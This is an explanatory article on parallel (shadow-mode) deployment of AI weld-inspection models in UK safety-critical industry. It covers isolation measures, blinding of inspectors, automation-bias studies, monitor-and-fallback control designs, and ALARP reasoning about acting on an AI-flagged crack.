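# Parallel Deployment of AI Alongside an Accepted Method in Safety-Critical Industry

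## What parallel deployment is and how it differs from advice, backup and live trials

Parallel deployment is a way to test an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a working plant before anyone relies on it. The system processes the same real cases as the method the plant already uses, but only the established method decides what happens. Staff record both sets of results and compare them. Software and vehicle engineers call this shadow mode. It lets nuclear sites, chemical works and similar places test the AI under real working conditions without its wrong answers affecting the plant. The comparison can also reveal mistakes in the established method, which a plant may not have checked case by case for years.

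A hypothetical plant joins steel pipes by welding. Any weld may hide a flaw, such as a gas pore or a strip where the metal failed to fuse. To check for flaws, a technician places a radiation source on one side of the joint and film on the other. The developed film, called a radiograph, shows flaws as differences in shade. A qualified inspector examines it and decides whether to accept the weld. If the inspector rejects the weld, the welder grinds it out and makes it again. Accepted welds go into service, perhaps for decades. The plant's managers now have an AI model that takes a scan of the same film and returns "accept" or "reject". They want to know how good the model is before they rely on it for any pipe.

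Real schemes come close to this. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), outlines one that the regulator worked through with Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station. One AI component would sort radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would sort the defects into acceptable and actionable. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only occasionally check the cleared ones. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new-build project.

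Weld inspection on a reactor's pipework is safety-critical, meaning that a failure of the inspection can contribute to serious harm. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a study for ONR, reserves that term for cases where a failure would have a significant impact on safety functions, and uses "safety-related" where the impact would be minor. The organisation legally responsible for the safety of the installation is the dutyholder. It may buy its AI from a contractor, but ONR points out that it remains legally accountable. The dutyholder also needs a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Britain that argument has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Each claim in a safety case usually needs evidence and a line of reasoning from the evidence to the claim,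 a pattern that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes from a standard for autonomous products. If nobody has tried an AI model on live work, the dutyholder has little evidence to support claims about it.

These distinctions depend largely on authority, which is the power of an output to determine what happens to the plant, product or waste. In the weld scheme that ONR examined, a person reviews any film the AI flags for an actionable defect and decides what to do. The AI has authority when it clears a film, because usually nobody looks at that film and the weld goes into service on the AI's output alone. Most of the saved labour presumably comes from these unexamined films. A parallel deployment saves no labour, since inspectors still examine every film.

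A decision's authority has little to do with how quickly it is made. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) defines a plant's control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and counts human operators as part of it. Weld inspection is outside that loop, since an inspector can spend an afternoon on a film without directly changing the plant's state. But the inspector's decision still determines whether a weld goes into service, and Bye warns that work outside the loop can leave latent faults that affect safety later.

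The AI in the example is a static model, which does not change after its developers have trained it. ONR's weld scheme also uses one. A learning model could run beside inspectors, but the records would then cover a series of slightly different models and would not show that any one of them was reliable. If the model learned from the inspectors' decisions, it would gradually pick up their mistakes as well as their skill.

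### Four conditions

An arrangement counts as a parallel deployment if it meets four conditions:

1. The AI system and the incumbent method receive the same live cases.
2. The AI's output has no route to action.
3. The incumbent method decides as it did before.
4. Somebody records both outputs for every case, so that a comparison is possible.

The incumbent method is the established procedure, tool or human inspection that a regulator, code or operator accepts for the task. In the example, it is the inspector's examination of the film, along with any related steps in the plant's procedures.

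"Live" means that a case comes from current work, in the order and condition the plant produces it, before anyone knows the right answer. How quickly the model must process it depends on the job. A model that processes the day's films overnight still gets live cases, but one that shadows a pressure controller has to produce its output within the same cycle. The two methods can also get different inputs. The inspector views the film on a light box, knows which welder made the joint and can ask for another exposure, while the model gets a scan. This still compares the two methods fairly as the plant would use them, provided somebody records the difference.

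During parallel deployment, the AI's output must not lead to action, either through people or through technical connections. If a supervisor reads the AI's results and sends two welds back because of them, the supervisor has given the model authority, even if it has no connection to the plant's systems. The plant therefore needs to restrict who may see the output, as well as keep the AI technically separate from its other systems.

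Keeping the accepted method unchanged is easier to get wrong, because the method can change without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the plant moves its inspectors from film to screens to give the AI good scans, or managers drop a second human inspection because the AI is also looking. The inspectors still make every decision, but their method is no longer quite the one that regulators or codes accepted, and the AI is now being compared with a method that has also changed.

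The records have to include agreements as well as disagreements, because ten disagreements in 50 films is a much higher rate than ten in 5,000. They also have to include the model version and the time of each output.

In a routine case, an inspector examines the developed film of weld 212, sees nothing wrong and accepts the weld, but the model returns "reject". The weld still goes into service. The log records a discrepancy, which is a case where the AI and the incumbent give different outputs, and nobody yet knows which is right.

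### What acceptance does and does not establish

The inspector's method is the accepted one, but methods become accepted for different reasons, so acceptance alone does not justify presuming the inspector right until someone proves otherwise. A regulator may have agreed to the method as part of a safety case, or an engineering code may prescribe it. Sometimes the method is simply common practice at competently run plants. Such practice can carry legal weight in Britain, where nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the means open. ONR notes that good practice often guides the judgement of whether a dutyholder has met those goals.

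None of these is a measurement of accuracy. A regulator who accepts a method judges it good enough for its role, given the other layers of protection around it, so an accepted method can still miss a fair amount. Engineers express this as a probability of detection, the share of real defects of a given kind and size that a method finds. A 2023 pilot study by two regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, gives a probability of detection of around 90% for human inspectors, supported by modelling, on structural inspections. The target for the AI in the 2026 weld scheme is a 90% probability of detection for actionable defects at 95% confidence, which ONR calls the current industry standard. This means the trial evidence has to be strong enough for 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 90%.

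So one missed defect in ten can be within the standard. Suppose 100 films at the invented plant contain defects that should lead to rejection, and the inspectors find 90. A model that agreed with them on all 100 films would get a perfect agreement score while missing the same ten defects.

A record with no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks. ONR's other use case in 2026 included sorting radioactive waste, where operators pick out certain items by eye and a gamma measurement backs them up. The existing process achieves zero "misconsignment" errors (items put in the wrong waste category), while the AI that might take over the visual step currently detects about 80%. The zero may well be right, since two different checks in sequence make a strong process. But it is reliable only if the search for errors was thorough, and a wrongly sorted item may go unnoticed once it is in the container.

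In a parallel deployment, the accepted method and the AI are both being tested, though decisions are based on the accepted method. They are based on it because it is accepted, but its outputs can still be wrong.

### Similar arrangements

Several other arrangements put an AI near an established method, and people describe some of them with the same words. Against the four conditions they come out like this:

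| Arrangement | Same live cases to both? | AI output without a route to action? | Incumbent decides as before? | Both outputs on record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replay of old data | No, the cases are old | Yes | Yes, it decided long ago | Yes, if the archive is complete |
| Adviser whose output the inspector sees | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the inspector's output is no longer independent |
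| Second reader | Yes | No, a disagreement triggers a review | No, the result depends on both | Yes |
| Limited live rollout | No, each case goes to one method | No | Only outside the rollout | No, one output per case |
| Redundant channels that vote | Usually | No, each vote counts | No | Possibly |
| AI in control, old logic as fallback | Yes | No | No, only after a handover | Not necessarily |

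Replay is the method most similar to parallel deployment and the natural first step. The plant feeds the model a few thousand archived films and compares its outputs with the decisions on file. This takes days, costs little and puts nothing at risk. It can also include films of welds that somebody later cut open, whose true condition is known. But the archive is a limited test because somebody chose which films to keep, the films come from earlier equipment and earlier welders, and the developers may have tuned the model on many of them. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems that train on data from a university hospital and then do worse at hospitals with a different mix of patients. They also find that the validity of a machine-learning component depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the training data varied in all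 the ways that will matter later. A parallel deployment tests those assumptions on the plant's actual work, including mundane problems that replay leaves out, such as a dirty scanner lens or a file under the wrong weld number.

Parallel deployment is most easily confused with advice, since both leave the decision with a human. In the other waste project in ONR's 2026 report, an AI system would analyse video of radioactive sludge and give operators a measure of how runny it is, and qualified staff would decide how far to fill the storage skip. The pilot study of 2023 called such a system "offline", meaning that its output could not affect the plant without human action. This is a much weaker property than having no route to action, because the output can still affect the plant by influencing the human. An inspector who sees a red box around a patch of film before deciding looks harder at that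 patch, and perhaps less hard at the rest. Adelard ranks informative and advisory systems as low risk in general but adds that one could still pose a high risk if it misled operators over critical decisions. Bye notes that a user may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

Using the model as an adviser also prevents a comparison with the accepted method, because once inspectors see the model's output, nobody can tell what they would have decided without it. Inspectors and the model together may well do better than either alone, but testing that requires a different trial.

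Scales of AI autonomy tend to skip parallel deployment because, even at their lowest level, the output goes to somebody who will use it. Adelard's scale runs from informative and advisory, through limited control, to fully autonomous. The scale in the 2023 pilot study starts with AI "being used as input to a decision-making process".

When an AI serves as a second reader, it and the first inspector each examine every film without seeing the other's result, just as in a parallel deployment. The difference is that when they disagree, as on weld 212, the second-reader rule sends the film to a senior inspector, who may reject the weld. The AI cannot reject a weld by itself, but it can prompt another review, and some welds will be scrapped that would otherwise have gone into service. Plants may be glad to give the AI this modest authority, but they should not count the run as a test in which it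 had no effect.

In a limited live rollout, the AI makes the actual decisions on a small share of the cases. CSIRO's *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency (RAI stands for responsible AI), describes a phased deployment in which a new version goes first to a subgroup of users and runs "alongside the old version". The two versions handle different cases, so this is not parallel deployment, despite the wording. In the weld plant, the model might decide on handrails and pipe supports while inspectors keep the pressure pipework. Each weld then gets only one output, so there are no discrepancies to study, only separate error rates for two different kinds of weld. A/B testing, which the same page also covers, has the same limit when each case goes to only one version. A rollout does show what happens when people act on the AI's output, which a parallel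 deployment cannot do.

In reliability engineering, "parallel" has an older and nearly opposite meaning. Parallel channels are redundant, so each can do the job if another fails. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 industrial uses of AI for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Their classification gives a "parallel safety system" as an example of diverse, redundant decision-making, a measure for controlling risk. Such a system must be able to act to provide any protection. The 2023 pilot study similarly suggests a two-out-of-four vote to make AI systems more robust. If four channels monitor a pressure vessel and any two can shut it down, an AI in one channel needs only one other vote to stop the plant, and its failure to vote can leave another channel one vote short. Saying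 that an AI "runs in parallel" therefore leaves unclear whether its output can affect what the plant does.

### An AI in control, with the old controller as safeguard

The last row of the table has the same components as a parallel deployment, but with the roles reversed. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers can often use a very capable AI in a hazardous process without having to show that the AI itself is safe. They propose keeping the old control logic and putting the AI on top of it. They describe two versions.

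Parallel deployment starts with a plant that has a control system and a separate, verified safety function, such as the reactor trip system in a nuclear power station. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor. In every cycle of the control loop, the monitor checks the state of the process and decides whether the AI or the existing logic will command the valves and pumps in the next cycle. Because it checks the process rather than the AI's output, it can leave the AI in control until the last moment at which switching is still safe. A monitor that checked the output would reject any command it could not recognise as sensible, including clever ones.

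If the AI performs badly here, the old logic takes over. If that happens too late, the safety function shuts the plant down as before. Safety still depends on the safety function, so the engineers have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with it. An AI that performs badly causes unwanted shutdowns, and Winther and Fredriksen therefore class the AI in this version as primarily a reliability problem. They would even let it keep learning while in control.

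The other version has no separate safety function, because the old control logic kept the process safe all by itself. Now the monitor and the old logic have to do everything between them, and the engineers must support three claims:

- The monitor detects that the process has left its defined bounds and hands over before the state becomes unsafe.
- The old logic can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it receives control.
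- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail.

A controller that has run a process smoothly for twenty years has mostly dealt with small deviations. As a fallback, it takes over only when trouble is already near, so its record is weaker evidence than it seems that it will work in that role. Winther and Fredriksen prefer a separate safety function but consider using the old controller as the fallback workable in many situations, depending mainly on how fast the process can change state and whether a handover can happen in time.

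Bye, discussing Winther's proposal, observes that with parallel systems the safety claim may rest on the traditional system and not on the AI. This is true of both Winther and Fredriksen's designs and parallel deployment. But in their designs the AI has authority by default and loses it when the monitor intervenes, whereas in a parallel deployment the AI never has authority and the accepted method keeps operating under its usual conditions.

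The fallback design would not work at the weld plant because it depends on a monitor that can detect a problem from the state of the process while there is still time to correct it. If a cracked weld is wrongly accepted, sensors would detect nothing until the pipe leaks, possibly years later. Inspection tasks often have no point at which handing back control would help, so a trial in which the AI has no authority is more valuable for them than for process control.

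### Four inspection workflows from the UK pilot

In workshops for the 2023 pilot study, regulators, nuclear operators and AI specialists considered four workflows for structural inspection, each with a different role for the AI (a machine-learning system).

The incumbent method, which is the starting point, uses no AI. People inspect a component and write a report, an automatic inspection runs as well, and a panel of experts reviews both sets of results and decides. An incumbent method may therefore be a whole process, including a committee and its paperwork.

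In the mildest change, the inspection report also goes to the machine-learning system, which acts as an adviser by giving the panel one more input. The workshop group thought it might help if a panel member represented the AI system in the discussion.

A more automated workflow omits the panel. The machine-learning system receives data from the automatic inspection, and its output leads directly to the decision. People can review these discrete decisions afterwards, but the AI's decision stands by default. In the last workflow, sensors monitor the component continuously, the machine-learning system processes the data stream, and its decisions take effect without review.

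None of the four is a parallel deployment. One has no AI to compare, and in the other three the AI's output leads to the decision, either directly or through the panel. The closest is the version in which the AI's output goes to the panel, and two changes would make it a parallel deployment. The output would have to go to a record that the panel does not see, and to test weld reading, the system would need the film. As drawn, it gets the inspection report, so it could not reveal a crack that the inspector overlooked, though it might be a useful check on how the panel weighs reports.

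ONR and the Environment Agency mention "parallel running with a static model" as something that may help people understand an AI system's performance, but they do not explain the arrangement. They list it with a zero-base benchmark and a diverse AI model, which suggests comparing an AI system with a frozen model more than running an AI beside human inspectors.

### Two hard cases

The AI can still affect the outcome when the inspector sees its output only after signing the decision. One way is by making the inspector want to reopen the case. If the AI has marked a faint line on weld 212 that does look like a crack, few conscientious inspectors would ignore it, nor should they. A plant needs a rule for such reports before the parallel deployment starts. Once a weld is sent back under that rule, the AI's output has affected what happens to it, and the case is no longer parallel from then on.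 The original decision must stay in the record unchanged.

Showing inspectors the AI's output after each decision can also gradually change how they make later ones. An inspector who sees the AI's answer after every film learns from it, and by the end of the month may have picked up the model's tendencies or learned to distrust it and lean the other way. The incumbent method would then no longer produce the same decisions as before. Delayed display is therefore compatible with parallel deployment only if each decision is final before the output is shown and the people who see the output do not decide further cases in the same run. The simple solution is to show the output to someone else or withhold it from the inspectors until the run is over.

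An AI that influences which data the plant collects is a clearer case. Even if its only output is a request for a second exposure when a film is hard to interpret, with no assessment of whether the weld is sound, the inspector gets films that would not otherwise exist and decides some cases differently because of them. The request is also an action in itself, since a technician has to go back to the pipe with a radiation source.

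The AI's influence is stronger when it chooses which welds to inspect. The 2023 pilot study distinguishes a system that acts as an adviser, recommending components for inspection, from one that acts as a supervisor, where nobody inspects a component if the AI suggests it needs no inspection. An uninspected weld goes into service without any decision by the incumbent method. It also leaves no inspector's result to compare with the AI's, so the comparison excludes the very cases in which the AI might have missed a problem.

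An AI that influences which data are collected therefore has authority, and the arrangement is not a parallel deployment. The plant can still log what the model would have requested, as long as nobody carries out the requests. It can also gather extra evidence for the comparison, such as ultrasonic scans of some welds, if it picks the welds at random or by a plan fixed in advance and withholds the results from the inspectors until they have made their decisions.

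## How the AI's output is kept from affecting the plant

An AI's output can affect the plant through cables and software, or through people who see it or merely know it exists. Ordinary engineering blocks the technical routes fairly well, but the human routes need rules, some of which are expensive.

### The route of one radiograph

Weld 212 is the one the inspector accepted and the model rejected. A technician develops its film and scans it before the inspector examines it. If the inspector marked a suspicious spot with a wax pencil before the scan, the model would get part of the inspector's answer along with the film. Scanning every film at this stage also stops anyone from choosing which ones the model gets. The original then goes to the light box as usual. The copy carries the weld number and a checksum, a short string computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file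 does, so staff can spot a damaged copy. Scanning can still disturb the accepted method, because a dirty scanner can scratch the film and a scratch can look like a crack.

The copy then crosses a one-way link, usually a data diode, which has a light source on the plant's side of an optical fibre, a detector on the AI's side and no fibre running back. A software fault or an intruder on the AI's computer cannot send anything to the plant over this link, because there is no hardware to carry the signal. A firewall can also block return traffic, but only until somebody changes its settings. The receiving computer cannot report a missing file through a diode, so the sender numbers the files and sends each one twice. If a number is still missing, somebody has to report it by phone. A small weld shop could instead use write-once discs that a technician carries across and never brings back.

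The AI runs on its own computer, so a crash or a full disk there cannot hold up the plant's inspection records. Its version stays fixed for the whole run. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) argues that anyone vouching for a continuously learning system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The plant also has to fix the scanner settings, the software that crops and brightens the image, and the score above which the model returns "reject", because each can change the result for a weld. If the supplier has to repair a bug, the count of results starts again with the repaired version.

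The computer records the model's output, such as "reject", with the underlying score and the time in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. It does this before anyone knows whether the weld is sound. Otherwise, a developer who learned that a weld was cracked could rerun the film with a slightly lower threshold and sincerely believe that the model had flagged it the first time. Someone outside the project can keep a checksum of each day's log to detect later tampering. The log also needs an entry when the model crashes or returns nothing, since the films that cause these failures may be the difficult ones.

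Only a data custodian outside the inspection department can open the log. The inspectors, their supervisor and the production manager cannot, and neither can the supplier, who has a commercial interest in the result. The only exception is for urgent findings, under a rule the plant agrees on before the run.

Once the inspector's decision on weld 212 is final, the plant sends it over the same one-way link. The custodian compares the inspector's decisions with the AI's outputs on the AI's side of the link, perhaps in monthly batches, so the comparison needs no path back to the plant.

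These measures are familiar at nuclear sites. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators expect established principles such as separation and segregation to remain applicable to AI (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024). Adelard is stricter about what a dutyholder may conclude from these principles. A claim that an AI component cannot affect safety functions needs "a very careful demonstration of the independence" of the component, even if it only produces logs or diagnostics, because an operator will interpret them. The demonstration depends on identifying everything the AI can do, so it is unlikely to succeed for a system with much autonomy. A parallel run is about the easiest case, because the model can only write to a log and the plant decides who reads it.

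### Technical leaks

Even with a one-way link, sending data to the AI can slow the plant's own network. Scans of radiographs are large files, and if they travel over the network that carries inspection records or alarms, they can delay both. The plant can lay a separate cable, which costs money, or send the scans at night, which means a scanning fault may go unnoticed until the next morning. The problem is worse in process control, where an AI that shadows a pressure controller needs fresh readings all the time. If it requests them directly from the controller, the controller spends processing time on replies. A passive tap, which copies signals already on the wire, avoids this, but engineers may have to wait for a shutdown to install one.

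The AI usually gets write access by accident. The account that fetches scans from the film archive may also have permission to change records there, and inspection software often saves its annotations next to the original image. An inspector who opens the file for weld 212 would then see the software's red box on it. A one-way link together with read-only accounts prevents this. Before the run, an engineer should also try to write to the archive from the AI's computer and confirm that the attempt fails. These restrictions make support slower, because the supplier can no longer log in through the plant's network to fix problems.

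Stray alarms come from features nobody remembered to switch off. A commercial product may send an email whenever it finds a defect, and the shift supervisor's address may still be in the settings from the demonstration. The plant should remove these functions, block outgoing mail, and then run a film with an obvious defect through the system to check that nobody receives an alert. With alerts off, a broken AI computer is hard to tell from a working one, so the custodian has to check every day that new entries are arriving.

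### Inspectors who see the output, or know about it

Inspectors who see the model's output before deciding may anchor on it, starting from its answer and adjusting too little. Anchoring contributes to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce the accuracy of the people who see them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced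 readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures do not carry over directly to practice.

Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers gave 19 "unremarkable" ratings out of 30 without the markings and 7 with them, while very experienced readers gave 19 both times. Because results differ this much between studies, a plant should not assume that its senior inspectors are immune.

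There is less evidence from industrial inspection, but it supports the same conclusion. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović's doctoral thesis (2016), dealt with the risks of mechanised inspection. In a later interview with BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, Bertović said the doctoral work had shown that automation can reduce certain known human errors but brings new risks, including overreliance.

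Inspectors are blinded to the AI's output, meaning they see none of it for any weld until the run is over. The drawback is that if the model correctly flags a crack the inspectors miss, the weld may stay in service until someone opens the log, unless the crack is reported sooner under the urgent-findings rule.

Blinding also has to cover indirect signs of the AI's output, such as the order of a work queue. In a German mammography study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could use either an AI-supported viewer or ordinary software, and the researchers planned to compare the two groups of examinations. But the worklist already displayed the AI's "normal" tags. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched software for the rest, partly because joint review meetings ran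 more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. Easy cases therefore tended to end up in the AI group, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. At the weld plant, a list that put the model's "reject" films at the top would reveal its output in much the same way.

Inspectors may also relax because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly checked and marked. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks of images, but five were left unmarked in the last. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area, so the students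 working after the robot seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. Monitoring only the minutes per film would not reveal this. Eye tracking did detect a small difference in a study of mammogram readers reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On images with cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second, against 0.47 without AI.

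Those readers saw the AI's results, but knowing that a second check exists seems to matter less when its results stay hidden. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked volunteers to find rare letters in images that imitated mammograms, either alone or as one of two inspectors. When neither inspector saw the other's marks, neither searched less than people working alone. In a second experiment, the later inspector saw marks that appeared to come from a reliable partner, and searched for 7.02 seconds per image, compared with 8.89 seconds for the earlier inspector. This is good evidence for blinding, although the sessions lasted about an hour and the partners were supposedly human. Inspectors who work beside a well-regarded AI for six months might still search less.

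A plant can test for that by slipping films with known defects into the normal work, as airports do when they project fake weapons into baggage scans. The test would need to start some months before the run to establish a baseline. People tend to miss targets they rarely encounter, so a large number of planted films might make the inspectors better than usual and change the method under test. Planting a few a month is safer, though it means a change takes longer to detect. Someone also has to make the films and withdraw each one before it leads a welder to grind a sound pipe.

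Inspectors may instead work more carefully because they know that someone will compare their decisions with the AI's. In Cymek's second experiment, inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks spent 8.89 seconds per image, while those working alone spent 7.62. The difference just missed statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. In a parallel deployment, this extra care could make the accepted method look more accurate than it normally is. If inspectors normally find 85% of serious defects but find 90% while the AI is running, the plant will overestimate their normal detection rate by five percentage points.

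To reduce this effect, managers can promise that nobody will use the results to assess individual inspectors, and keep the run going until the novelty wears off. They give up a chance to identify a weak inspector and pay for a longer run, but this is better than trying to avoid the effect by hiding the run. The inspectors would probably notice that someone was scanning every film, and would have good reason to resent it. The plant can also compare rejection rates with those of the previous year.

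### Schedules and budgets

Managers can let the AI's output affect inspections even when nobody uses it to decide about a particular weld. Suppose the AI's monthly figures look good, and the production manager leaves an inspector's post vacant, expecting the AI to take over some of the work soon. The remaining inspectors then have less time for each film, which affects how carefully they examine every later weld.

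CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give a nuclear example of how an AI system can indirectly affect a reactor. The system analyses maintenance records for the reactor's turbine plant to see which jobs staff could skip. Less maintenance could cause more false alarms that stop the turbine, which may in turn shut down the reactor. The reactor's safety systems would then have to act more often, even though the AI has no connection to the reactor.

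The plant can guard against this by fixing staffing, time per film and the number of second inspections in writing for the length of the run, and by keeping interim results from anyone who sets them. It then pays for both the full inspection team and the trial, possibly for a year or more. Even if the first months go well, it cannot stop early unless it agreed on a stopping rule beforehand.

### The Competence Shadow model

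*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a theoretical model that explains why a person should finish their own analysis before seeing the AI's. It models hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could cause harm. The "shadow" is what an AI-generated list keeps engineers from considering. The model has four mechanisms. Engineers think mostly of hazards like the ones on the list, spend most of their effort checking those entries, and doubt hazards that they found but the AI did not. The fourth mechanism is time pressure, as managers cut the schedule because the AI's draft took only minutes.

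Siddique compares several ways of working. When the person goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, the expected quality of the final analysis is:

E[Q] = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

The symbols have these meanings:

- Q is the share of all safety-critical issues that the final analysis contains, and E[Q] is its expected value.
- q_h is the probability that the person finds a given issue alone.
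- q_AI is the same probability for the AI.
- η_accept is the probability that the person accepts a correct AI finding that they had missed.
- ρ_rev ("reverse anchoring") is how far the person's analysis narrows the AI's search, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.

Siddique sets q_h at 0.85, q_AI at 0.65, η_accept at 0.70 and ρ_rev at 0.30. The person misses 15% of the issues, and the AI adds 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.65, or about 0.048. The total is 0.898, almost five percentage points better than the person alone.

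If the AI goes first, the model gives only 0.68. Siddique assumes that the AI's list leaves 80% of the possible failures in view, that reviewers save 30% of their effort for searching independently, that they keep 70% of the findings the AI lacks, and that managers cut the time by 40%. Multiplied together, these leave reviewers with about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. The same person and AI then do much worse together than the person does alone.

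Siddique chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. The formula for the human-first order also assumes part of its conclusion. None of its terms can be negative, so the AI can never make the result worse. That may be tolerable for hazard lists, where a false entry mostly wastes time, but in weld inspection a false alarm can lead a welder to grind out a sound joint. The formula also assumes that the AI is as good at finding issues the person missed as it is at finding issues in general, but a faint crack on a poor film is probably hard for both.

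The two results also assume different amounts of time. Siddique's description of the human-first order allows for time pressure on the person's own analysis, but the worked example leaves it out. Applying the same 40% cut lowers q_h from 0.85 to 0.51, and the formula gives about 0.67, slightly below the AI-first result. So in this model the human-first order has a large advantage only if managers leave the person enough time, which is a good reason to set the inspectors' schedule in writing.

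In a blinded parallel run, nobody may act on the AI's findings, so η_accept in the formula is zero and decision quality equals q_h, the quality of the inspectors' own decisions.

### Experiments on reading order

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the most direct test of the order, in medical diagnosis. Physicians worked without AI, with AI advice alongside the clinical information, or with AI advice after making their own initial diagnosis. Those who saw the advice last did best. They had processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. This supports Siddique's preference for human-first work. But the physicians without AI did worst, whereas in Siddique's example the AI-first order does far worse than a person working alone. The example may therefore overstate the harm of the AI-first order, at least for medical diagnosis.

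The acceptance rate of 0.70 also looks optimistic. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and detecting faked videos. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgement in only 34% of cases. Using 0.34 in Siddique's formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the result from 0.898 to 0.873 and removes about half of the AI's benefit. *The Devil's Advocate*, an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, offers a possible explanation. Advice that arrives after a diagnosis makes any contradiction more obvious, and senior experts in particular may see it as a threat to their professional standing. Having people decide before they see the AI's advice protects their judgement, but it may also make them more likely to defend that judgement against the advice.

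Berger and colleagues tested a way around this, in which the person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which would be a heavy load for a weld shop. Like a second reader, the AI would also have some authority, so a plant could not use this method during a parallel run. But a blinded run produces the separate judgements the method needs. To estimate how the method would perform on its own welds, the plant would only have to ask a second inspector, who knows neither answer, to read film 212 and the other films on which the first inspector and the model disagreed.

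## What to do when the AI reports a danger that the official method missed

Weld 212 enters service on Friday. The inspector has accepted it, but the model has rejected it, marking a 15-millimetre line along the edge of the weld as a crack, with a score near the top of its scale. Nobody may act on that output during the parallel run. If the model is right, the plant will fill a cracked pipe with steam despite having a warning in its own records. If the model is wrong, acting on the warning would waste time and give the model influence that a parallel deployment has to exclude.

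### The argument for checking the weld

The argument for acting runs like this:

1. The dutyholder must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
2. The model's report is information about a risk.
3. Checking the report is cheap compared with a failed weld.
4. So the dutyholder must check it.

The duty to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and ALARP is the everyday name for its test. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes the meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. An employer may omit a precaution only if it can show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of UK government principles for the nuclear industry,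 makes clear that the duty does not require employers to remove risk at any cost.

A manager can often fairly argue that the plant already meets this duty by using the accepted method, since ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) treats relevant good practice as normally sufficient. But ONR also regards the duty as ongoing, so new circumstances can reopen the question, and HSE warns that even a universal practice may not satisfy the duty. Once somebody has a specific reason to doubt weld 212, the inspector's method is not enough to establish that weld 212 is sound, even though it is good evidence about welds in general.

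It is less obvious whether an unproven model gives such a reason. The legal threshold is low. HSE cites a 1993 ruling that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger, not actual danger, and ONR counts the possibility of harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. But a model that flagged welds at random would provide no evidence of where the cracks are.

Suppose the plant makes 10,100 welds, of which 100 have serious cracks. The inspectors find 90 of these and clear the other ten, along with 10,000 sound welds. The model reports six of the ten missed cracks, but also 500 sound welds, so only about one in 84 of its reports is right. Even so, a report raises a cleared weld's chance of having a serious crack from about one in a thousand to about twelve in a thousand. Each report is almost certainly false, but it still gives information about risk unless the model flags cracked and sound welds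 equally often. Tests on archived films should give some idea of whether it does before the run.

The cost of checking depends mostly on when the plant checks. Suppose a failure would cause £20 million of harm, one serious crack in a hundred eventually causes a failure, and a second inspector finds half of the cracks the first one missed. A second look at one reported film then prevents about £1,200 of expected harm and costs perhaps £50 in an inspector's time, so it would be very hard to call the cost grossly disproportionate.

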